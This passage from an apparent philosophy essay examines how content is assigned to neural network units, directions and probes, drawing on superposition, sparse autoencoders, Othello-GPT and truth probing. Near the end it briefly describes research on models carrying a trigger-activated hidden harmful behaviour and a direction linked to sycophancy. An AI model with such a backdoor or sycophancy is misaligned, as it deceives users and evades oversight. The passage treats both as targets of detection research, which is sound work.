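The unit might respond to something that cats and cars have in common. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, uses the example of sleekness. If the unit detected sleek things, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that such units respond only to cats and cars.

Olah and colleagues also used *feature visualization*, in which a program adjusts an image to make a unit respond more strongly. For this unit, the program produced images of cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This is causal evidence, since the program adds only what raises the unit's response.

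The sleekness test can rule out only the properties that someone thinks to try. It also can't rule out the property of being a cat or a car, which all cats and cars share. To say that the unit tracks no shared property, we have to exclude such lists and count only properties with a reasonably simple description.

The connections into a unit provide another kind of evidence. Olah and colleagues examined the weights leading into a family of curve-detecting units and could read in those weights a method for detecting curves. They saw no sign of a second cause of firing, although they did not understand many of the smaller weights. If the cat-and-car unit got its response to cats from one set of inputs and its response to cars from another, that would count against a shared property, even if nobody had thought of the right property to test.

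### What could the unit represent?

Suppose 100 photographs include 10 with a cat, 10 with a car and none with both. The unit fires for 9 of the cats, 8 of the cars and nothing else.

| Candidate | Forward probability | Backward probability | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.221 |
| car | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.163 |
| cat or car | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.536 |

The forward probability selects "cat", so all 8 responses to cars would be mistakes. That is hard to believe, because the unit responds to cars almost as reliably as to cats.

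Mutual information selects the disjunctive content "cat or car", and a preference for short mappings doesn't change this. At 8 bits a word, "cat or car" has a total description length of 36.2 bits for the 100 photographs, compared with 51.6 for "cat". But the network has to label cats and cars differently, and a state that means "cat or car" doesn't explain how it does so. The statistics also closely resemble those of the predator that avoided bees and droneflies, where the disjunction seemed wrong.

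We could instead say that the unit has several contents and that the context selects one of them. Suppose another unit responds to fur. The cat-and-car unit then has the content "cat" when the fur unit also fires and "car" when it doesn't. A theory based on the best match would need a rule about which contexts count, because each context can have its own best content, so adding contexts never makes the overall match worse. If "a car is in view" counted as a context, the unit could never be wrong about cars. We could allow only the network's other states as contexts, but then the fur unit does part of the representing, and it seems more natural to treat the two units together as the vehicle.

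Perhaps the unit has no content at all. Usher's theory allows for this, unlike most theories of this kind, on which some candidate nearly always matches best. If the network has another unit that is a better guide to cats, "cat" fails his backward condition, while "car" and "cat or car" fail the forward one. But the unit still carries half a bit of information that could help the network label the photograph, and if the unit represents nothing, we can't explain that contribution by what it represents.

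Adding function doesn't obviously reduce the number of contents. If training counts as a kind of selection, it may have favoured the unit's response to cats because this helped with cat labels, and its response to cars because this helped with car labels. The unit would then have two functions, and we would still have to say which one determines whether the unit is right to fire in response to a car.

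The remaining option is to choose a different vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes what a network's vehicles are from what they represent. Best-match theories address only what vehicles represent, since they rank contents for a vehicle that someone has already chosen. If we also used these theories to choose the vehicle, we could keep combining units until we found a match for almost any content.

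### Populations of neurons

Brain cells can also respond to more than one thing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to pictures of both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. The two actors starred in the same sitcom, so this cell, unlike the cat-and-car unit, might track a property they share.

Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection ‘locating representations in the brain’*, point out that philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether vehicles are local or spread across the brain. Many neuroscientists now take the basic unit of representation to be a population of neurons. They describe its activity as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The population tracks a feature if the point's position along some direction in this space varies systematically with the feature.

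Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, illustrate this with two neurons that both respond to two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

If X is 6 and Y is 2, then n₁ is 4 and n₂ is 2. We can't recover X from n₁ alone, because n₁ would also be 4 if X were 2 and Y were 6. But adding the two responses always gives X, and subtracting n₂ from n₁ always gives Y.

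A best-match theory gives a misleading result when applied to one neuron at a time. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, like two independent coin tosses, and neuron n₁ responds to their sum. Then n₁ shares 0.5 bits with X, 0.5 bits with Y and 1.5 bits with the sum. The theory implies that n₁ represents the sum, even if the animal only needs to know X and Y separately.

Hacohen and Vishne's main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue signalled whether they should report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of movement, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. In the activity of the population as a whole, though, movement and colour had separate directions, roughly at right angles to each other.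 Both features were available on every trial, and the one the monkey was supposed to ignore still slightly affected its choices.

Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the same population activity represents both movement and colour, and they argue that this makes its contents depend partly on researchers. They start from the premise that representation is *exclusive*. A state that represents red is wrong whenever it occurs without red, whatever else is present, so it can't also represent "red or moving left". One state can therefore have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two functions or two directions in the space of activity. Both of these may be natural, but they are present at once, and Hacohen and Vishne think only a researcher can consider one without the other. If they are right, the contents that neuroscientists assign don't meet the naturalist constraint.

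A honeybee's dance can be right about the direction of the nectar and wrong about its distance, and this doesn't depend on anyone choosing which to consider. Similarly, a population's position along its movement direction and its position along its colour direction could be two vehicles with one content each. Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole population as a single vehicle because every neuron contributes to both directions. But the same neurons can contribute to two different directions, and the population's position along one can vary while its position along the other stays the same.

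This reply requires a principled way to choose the directions, because the neurons' own axes are directions too. In the two-neuron example, those axes track the sum and the difference of X and Y.

### Three features in two dimensions

The two-neuron example has exactly as many features as neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of code as a rotation by 45 degrees. If we start with one neuron for each feature and rotate the two feature directions, both neurons respond to both features. The directions stay at right angles, so rotating them back recovers both features without loss.

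Sometimes the features outnumber the neurons. Suppose a network has only two units for cats, cars and trees, and gives each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others:

cat = (0.5, 0.87), car = (0.5, −0.87), tree = (−1, 0)

Each number is the amount by which a unit's activity moves above or below its resting level. The first unit rises by 0.5 for both cats and cars, so by itself it is a cat-and-car unit. The second unit rises for cats and falls for cars, so its activity distinguishes the two.

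We read off a feature by taking the dot product of the activity and that feature's direction, as with the face cells. A cat alone gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the other two. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which would leave only "cat". But if a cat and a tree appear together, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87), and the dot product is 0.5 for both features. If all three appear, the directions cancel and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none of them is present.

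These errors matter only when features occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in half of all pictures, half of the pictures contain two or more of them, but if each appears in only 1 percent, about 3 pictures in 10,000 do. In the second case the network can store the third feature and the errors will rarely matter. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*.

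In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they stored all five in a pentagon.

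Superposition would explain the cat-and-car unit without assuming that cats and cars share a property. The network would have separate directions for cats and cars, and the unit's axis would lie partly along both. However, finding polysemantic units doesn't establish that superposition causes them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis and cite work showing that polysemantic units can form even when there are enough units for every feature. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that features may overlap because their meanings are related, so overlapping directions aren't necessarily a sign of crowding either.

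Superposition also relies on a distinction between features and mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues say that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat+car" seems to be a mixture, but they find it difficult to define the difference. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Lewis would say that some properties are more natural than others. Without such a distinction, we could redescribe the three features as two and say that nothing is in superposition.

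### Choosing the vehicles

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find directions in the activity of the first. It learns a *dictionary*, a long list of directions, and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active directions

The reconstruction error measures how far the sum is from the original activity. The number λ sets the penalty for using directions, so a higher λ leads to fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. This is again a tradeoff between fit and simplicity, but here it applies to choosing the vehicles instead of their contents.

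In the example with three features, a cat produces the activity (0.5, 0.87). We can reconstruct this exactly using the two units' own axes, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87 and a penalty of 1.37λ. Using the cat direction takes a strength of 1, so the penalty is only λ. If features usually appear one at a time, training therefore favours directions for cats, cars and trees over the axes of the two units.

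The same objective can also favour directions that are too specific. A cat and a car together produce the activity (1, 0). Describing this with the cat and car directions incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a single direction for "cat and car together" would incur only λ. A large enough dictionary could have a separate direction for every common combination.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, address this by replacing the penalty with description length. For each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model is processing, the description takes at most about

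active directions × (bits for each strength + log₂ of the dictionary's size)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify an active direction. One autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 directions, so identifying one takes about 14.6 bits. About 65 directions are active at a time. If each strength takes 7 bits, sending them all takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activity of all 768 units directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

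At the other extreme, each possible text of 128 tokens could have its own direction. Only one would be active at a time, but specifying which one would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, which seems to come from multiplying 1,999 by 7. Their formula adds the two numbers instead, which gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the autoencoder's 1,405. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the autoencoder captures only 93 percent of the variance in the activity.

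We can also use description length to decide when a combination should have its own direction. Suppose cats and cars each appear in 10 percent of pictures, independently of each other. Recording whether each is present takes 0.938 bits per picture with one direction for cats and one for cars. It takes 0.954 bits with separate directions for "cat only", "car only" and "both", so two directions are better. But if cats and cars appeared together in 8 percent of pictures, the three directions would take only 0.685 bits. If they always appeared together, one direction would be enough, so this method can't separate properties that always coincide.

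When Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their method to images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used directions for pen strokes. Autoencoders with more active directions learned small fragments, and those with fewer learned whole digits.

When we compared mappings for the dog cell, we counted the length of each mapping once, so it mattered less as the number of occasions grew. With an autoencoder, we have to specify the active directions again for every token, so the preference for a smaller dictionary doesn't fade. But neither formula has a term for cats or cars. Even if an autoencoder finds a direction that responds to cats, we still have to ask whether the direction's content is "cat", "fur" or "picture of a cat".

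### Do different runs find the same directions?

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers. If the directions it finds are a network's real vehicles, runs that start from different numbers should find the same directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats this agreement as a minimum requirement for having found the true features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared training runs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a direction as shared if its closest match in the other run pointed nearly the same way. Two runs with about 131,000 directions each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. With a smaller model and fewer directions, the figure was 42 percent. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the directions in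 a typical run had no match in any other run. Many of these were easy to describe in words, so a single run misses directions that researchers would find meaningful.

Agreement between runs falls as the dictionary grows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), runs with 512 directions matched on 91.8 percent of them, runs with 4,096 on 87.0 percent, and runs with 32,768 on 54.5 percent. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistency, reports that careful choices in designing and training the autoencoder can make agreement high.

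In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2. These autoencoders kept only the 64 strongest directions for each token. About 52 percent of the directions reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Autoencoders with the standard penalty were more consistent (81 percent of directions were stable) but reconstructed the activity less well.

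Removing unstable directions harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Very few of the resulting directions were stable, but automatically generated descriptions of the directions could still score well. So a convincing description is weak evidence that a direction is a vehicle.

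Matching directions may also play different roles in different runs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing a direction had the same effect as removing its match in each of four other runs. In three vision-network settings, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 directions passed this test in all four runs.

Reproducibility isn't enough to make a direction a vehicle, since the axes of a network's own units are the same every time anyone looks, and they include the axis of the cat-and-car unit. Instability doesn't show that nothing is there either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions in different runs lay in much the same region of the space, even though the directions themselves differed. When they used artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane, each run found the plane but divided it up differently.

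Suppose a network represents hue by a position on a circle in such a plane. One run might produce directions for red, yellow and blue, and another for orange, green and purple. The vehicle could be the position in the plane, with a mapping that assigns a hue to every point on the circle, so we wouldn't have to decide which run was right.

Even if different runs agreed, researchers would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders on the directions that a larger autoencoder had found. Many of those directions turned out to be combinations of directions from a smaller autoencoder, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply get closer to basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for basic units in another way or choose the size that suits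 their task.

Egan thought that contents were a matter of convenience but vehicles were real. Choosing by task would make the vehicles a matter of convenience too, at least when researchers find them with autoencoders. The directions that recur in nearly every run are better candidates for real vehicles, because what a network represents can't depend on the starting numbers in the researchers' tool.

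## Testing content assignments in trained neural networks

Researchers who have chosen a vehicle in a network still have to find out what it represents. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every unit, change any activity and rerun the network on the same input. This gives them two ways to test a proposed content.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from the network's activity. If it does well on new inputs, the activity carries information about the property. An *intervention* changes the activity while the input stays the same. If the output changes as we would expect from the proposed content, the network uses that information.

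Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers criteria for representation that researchers can check with such tests. As Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets them out, there are three:

- *Information:* the activity carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the network uses this information to perform a particular task.
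- *Misrepresentation:* the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Goldstein and Levinstein give an example from grammar. After the words "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Suppose a probe finds a direction in the model's activity that tracks whether "these" is singular or plural. If researchers edit the activity from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model uses that information. The edited activity also misrepresents "these" as singular, which explains the wrong prediction.

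Yetman rejects the third criterion because accuracy doesn't by itself explain success. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will get lost if they always read it the wrong way round, while one who keeps to the highways will do well even if their map is wrong about all the other streets. But the criterion only requires that error be possible, and both maps meet it. A better reason to give it a smaller role is that it doesn't help us choose between contents, since "dog" and "dog or fox" can both be false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a condition that a good theory of content must satisfy, not as what determines content.

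### When the probe does the work

Information is easy to find in a network. Each layer gets its information from the one before, so by the data-processing inequality no layer can carry more information about a dog in a photograph than the photograph does. If representing something only required carrying information about it, the input would represent everything at least as well as any later layer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the eye. The retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process that information further before it is easy to use.

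A powerful probe can do this processing itself. If a layer only stored its input text, a large enough probe could learn to detect whether the text contained an even number of e's, even though the network had never counted them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 labels. For a *control task*, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No rule of English predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

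| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, and it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its success is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

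Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent compared with 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

Two papers object to this method. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could be responsible for success on a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a network with random weights replaced the trained one, so the trained network must have contributed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people memorise words too. It recommends more complex probes because a simple one may miss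 what a network has learned.

The right probe depends on the question. To measure how much information a layer contains, we should use the most powerful probe available. To find out what the layer represents for the rest of the network, we need to know what later layers can use, and a probe much more powerful than those layers may extract information they can't. If a small probe succeeds, the later layers could probably extract the same information, though they might be able to even if it fails.

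Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a total number of bits:

length of the probe + Σ log₂(1 / probability the probe gives to the correct label)

This has the same form as the rule for choosing a simple mapping, with the probe as the mapping. Voita and Titov had about 950,000 words to label. With 45 possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for a total of more than 5,000 kilobits. With a probe on ELMo's first layer, the parts of speech took 85 kilobits and the random labels took 470, although the accuracies were fairly close (97.5 and 91.9 percent). On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 percent compared with 93.7), but they still took more bits (267 kilobits compared with 163).

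They also measured description length without describing the probe directly. In this version, the probe learns from a small portion of the labels, predicts the next portion, then learns from that too, and so on. The description is short if the probe can pick up the pattern from a few examples. The results were similar, at 96 kilobits for the parts of speech and 515 for the random labels.

If we prefer simpler mappings, we have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity. Probes partly avoid this problem, because we can measure their complexity in the same kinds of operation that the network performs. A linear probe, for example, is roughly as powerful as one step of further processing. But Baker and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be weaker than a step of processing in the brain, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or stronger, since each neuron connects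 to relatively few others. Researchers also still choose the labels. Limiting the probe's complexity can show that nouns are easy to read from a layer, but not that "noun" is a better description than some equally easy alternative nobody tried.

### Changing the activity

A network may never use the information that a probe finds. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. One method, *amnesic probing*, removes a property's direction from the activity and checks whether the network performs worse. If h is the activity and w is the probe's direction, the new activity is

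h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

We can try this on the network that stored cats, cars and trees at 120 degrees to each other in two units. A car produces the activity (0.5, −0.87), and the cat direction is (0.5, 0.87). Removing the cat direction leaves about (0.75, −0.43). The dot product for "cat" is now 0, but the one for "car" has dropped from 1 to 0.75. If the network then failed to recognise the car, we might wrongly conclude that it recognises cars by using information about cats.

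Harding proposes a *control condition* to catch such cases. An intervention on one property should leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. In this example, the prediction for "car" changes, so the intervention fails the condition.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may have a backup mechanism. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Preventing either one alone would not have saved the house. With a network, researchers can rerun the same input and remove each possible cause separately, then both together.

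### The network that learned Othello

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's color. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of Othello games written as lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". They did not give it the rules or any description of the board, yet 99.99 percent of the moves it predicted were legal. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained it again with a quarter of the tree of possible games missing. In tests on games from the whole tree, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal.

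They then trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, or about one square per board. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this accuracy does not establish that the model represents the board, because a powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activity and compute the board from them. This was a serious worry because only nonlinear probes succeeded.

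Interventions gave much better evidence. When Li and colleagues edited the model's activity to change what the model seemed to represent about a square, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. The list of moves stayed the same, so the list alone cannot explain the new predictions.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read the board if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. To see why this matters, let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

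m = c × t

is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it doesn't. Suppose the model stores m and t. A probe for colour then has to calculate m × t, and a linear probe can't multiply. It can be right about at most three of the four combinations. If all four are equally common, m alone carries 0 bits about the disc's colour, but m and t together carry 1 bit.

A nonlinear probe can read both whether a disc is "black" and whether it is "mine", so information alone doesn't favour either content. Limiting the probe's complexity selects "mine". Function also supports "mine", because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a model that represents discs as "mine" or the opponent's needs only one set of rules. Simplicity here depends on how the network stores the board, not on the length of the words we use to describe it.

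Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding a vector at each layer to change its encoding of a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves fitted the new board. They found that late in the game the model often computes its move before the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. Harding's use criterion is relative to a task, so it allows the same activity to represent the board for early moves but not for late ones. Yetman thinks representations should be more general than this, in the way that a map of Toronto helps to explain any trip across the city.

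In 2024 Lin and colleagues reported that the model relies partly on a patchwork of heuristics. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the model as using thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few simple principles, to get from board positions to moves. This is evidence against the idea that the model represents the rules of Othello as a person would. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model represents the discs, because the narrow rules still need disc positions as input.

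The list of moves determines the board, so each state has another candidate content. A state that seems to mean that the disc on E4 is mine could instead mean that the moves so far form one of a vast number of possible lists. This content is true on exactly the same occasions and would lead us to expect the same results from every edit. The main reason to reject it is that it takes far longer to write down.

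We can also ask which board the state is about. Suppose two people play on a wooden board and someone records one of their moves wrongly. The model will follow the written list, so its state may be false of the wooden board but true of the board the list describes. The state is more plausibly about the board the list describes, because the model learned only from lists.

### Looking for truth

Researchers would like to know whether a language model represents a statement as true, since this could show when the model is lying or mistaken. But truth is harder to test for than the position of a disc. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), whose results Yetman describes, trained probes on the activity of LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters, using six sets of true and false statements. The probes classified between 72 and 97 percent of statements correctly. On negated versions of the statements,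 their accuracy dropped sharply, and some did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected something correlated with truth in the original statements but not in general.

A simple model shows how a probe could do worse than chance. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let g be 1 if the main words in a statement usually go together and −1 if they don't. The last column gives the score, t + 2g, from a probe that classifies a statement as true if the score is above zero.

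| Statement | t | g | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The probe is right about both original statements and wrong about both negated ones, even though the network in this model has a direction for truth. So failure on negated statements does not by itself show that truth is missing from the activity. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did badly on negated statements even after training on all the original statements and some other negated ones. If the activity had contained a clear linear direction for truth, this training should have made it easier to find.

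Yetman replies that we still learn something when a probe detects a correlate of truth, because the network's activity then carries information about truth indirectly. Similarly, cells in the primary visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain uses them to find out about objects. Yetman adds that if every probe failed, that would be good evidence that the information was missing.

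This reply supports the claim that the activity carries information, but it doesn't show that "true" is the right content. In the example, g carries 1 bit about truth if all the statements are affirmative and 0 bits if half of them are negated. Retinal patterns are a better guide to objects than g is to truth, because their connection to objects holds across most of the situations an animal meets.

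*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria for deciding whether a state represents something as true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's first two criteria. Coherence requires beliefs to fit together, so a state that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false. Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across topics. The probes that failed on negated statements did not meet the coherence criterion.

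Researchers could test whether a direction in a model's activity represents truth or familiar combinations of words by adding the same vector in that direction to the activity for every statement. If the direction represents truth, the model should start to treat all the statements as true. If it represents which words go together, the model should treat affirmative statements as true and negated ones as false. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark as an example of a causal test of a probe's direction.

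A direction can also be useful without having the content its name suggests. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers asked a model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the average activity for one answer from the average for the other. The resulting direction separated inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the large difference in activity between the two kinds of input, which many directions would pick up. The direction's success is therefore no reason to think it represents danger, or the truth of the answer "yes".

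### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein assess language models against five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. Internal states should carry information, help to cause behaviour, support reasoning of a familiar kind, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from selection. They argue that there is strong evidence that language models meet each condition. Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the game Othello, supports the first two, since researchers could use probes to decode the board from its internal activations, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted.

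For structure, they cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a language model, sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum. The model then had to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the pairings were random. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model then scored 36 percent on the same measure.

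The rotated test is good evidence that the model has learned how colours are related and hasn't just memorised the codes. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of properties can have the same structure, and the test also illustrates this limit. The model's structure fitted the original and rotated codes equally well, so structure alone can't determine which colour a state stands for.

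Their argument about selection depends on how networks learn. Training repeatedly changes each weight by the rule

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

where the slope is how quickly the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors, rises as the weight increases. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that these changes aren't random, as mutations are, but don't think this matters. Both processes set a standard for how a system normally works. The rule also supports a further comparison. Once a weight is at a value where moving it either way would increase the loss, the slope is zero and training leaves it there. The weight then keeps its value because of what it does, much as a trait persists because it helps an animal survive.

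Even if training can give a state a function, we still have to say what that function is. Most of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text. A state that helps the model continue an article by someone who believes the Earth is flat has performed its function, regardless of whether that belief is true.

The distality problem is also harder for language models. Text about cats causes the activity that seems to be about cats, and usually corresponds to it more closely than cats do. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain connects cats to the activity. This makes "cat" a possible content, but it doesn't exclude "text about cats". Neander's rule would exclude the text only if training favoured responding to it as a means of responding to cats. Training on text seems to do the opposite. If it favours keeping track of cats at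 all, it does so because this helps to predict words. Later training, in which people or other models rate the answers, may favour being right about cats themselves.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open exactly what in the world they represent. Yetman concludes that some of the behaviour of language models depends on representations, but takes no position on whether those representations are about text or the wider world.

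### Content from a causal role

Another way to assign content is *causal abstraction*, which matches a network's states with the variables in a simpler causal model. On an account of content based on this method, a state gets its content from the causal role of the variable it matches.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first adds a and b and then adds c to their sum:

S = a + b

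output = S + c

We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6. In the second run S should be 9. We copy the state that we think stands for S from the second run into the first. If it does stand for S, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it stands only for a, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. When the output matches the first prediction for many such pairs of runs, we have good evidence that the state plays the role of S.

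This test combines use with a precise prediction, but it still needs the mapping between states and variables to be simple. Barez and colleagues report a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a complex enough mapping can match a causal model to any network, even one with random weights. Putnam's argument about the rock raises the same difficulty.

If the mapping is suitably simple, causal role seems to work well for assigning a content such as "the sum of a and b". It works less well for "dog", because, as with the machine that counted barks, we could replace "dog" with "burglar" without changing any prediction about what happens when we copy states.

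Chalmers describes a similar division between information and use. Information works well for perception, where the system has something in front of it to detect, but less well for abstract contents such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract contents but often leaves them indeterminate. He reports that most people therefore think neither can give a complete theory alone, and that theories increasingly combine the two. He adds that no current theory is close to complete.

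A direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet shows how informational fit and function can be used together to assign content. Researchers found the direction with a sparse autoencoder. It responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, but it can also respond to other bridges, so informational fit alone does not settle whether it means "Golden Gate Bridge" or something broader. When the researchers raised its activity to ten times the original value, the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even said it was the bridge. This supports the narrower content, which would make responses to other bridges mistakes.

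The combination is less helpful for a direction that responds when the model is being sycophantic. That direction carries information about sycophancy and may help cause it. But Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the direction might help make the model sycophantic without representing sycophancy.

Beliefs and goals are also harder to test because their contents are whole propositions. As Chalmers notes, a system with active concepts for killing and for humans could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress by using one probe for names, one for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together these could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". But a system can either believe a proposition or want it to be true, and Chalmers doubts that current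 probes extend easily to goals.

### Can correlations identify a mistake?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that methods based on correlation can't tell a correct representation from an error. They mainly criticize work that compares networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activity in each. Two networks could match perfectly on this test because both respond to a cow at night as they do to a horse. The comparison would not show whether both networks represent horses and make the same mistake, or represent something broader.

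An online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, adds that a mistaken network could look polysemantic. If a direction responds to horses and to cows at night, researchers might conclude that it has two unrelated contents when it represents only horses and is sometimes wrong.

This objection is too strong if it applies to all theories based on correlation. The cell that fired at one fox in five still matched "dog" better than "dog or fox", so on a best-match theory, its responses to foxes were mistakes. The objection is more persuasive about systematic errors. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and at first reaches left for things on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about location as before, so the amount of information doesn't reveal the error. A best-match theory that used only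 the new correlations would swap the contents "left" and "right", and then there would be no error.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to identify mistakes. We could specify a task, such as recognising people, so that a face response to an electrical outlet counts as an error. Or we could assume that later parts of the system can only decode information in a limited way. If a linear decoder can't completely separate faces from things that look like faces, the cases it gets wrong are misrepresentations. The second proposal gives simplicity a role in explaining error, because a more complex decoder might handle those cases correctly. But it still requires us to specify a task, because the same limited decoder might make fewer errors if its task were to detect anything that looks like a face.

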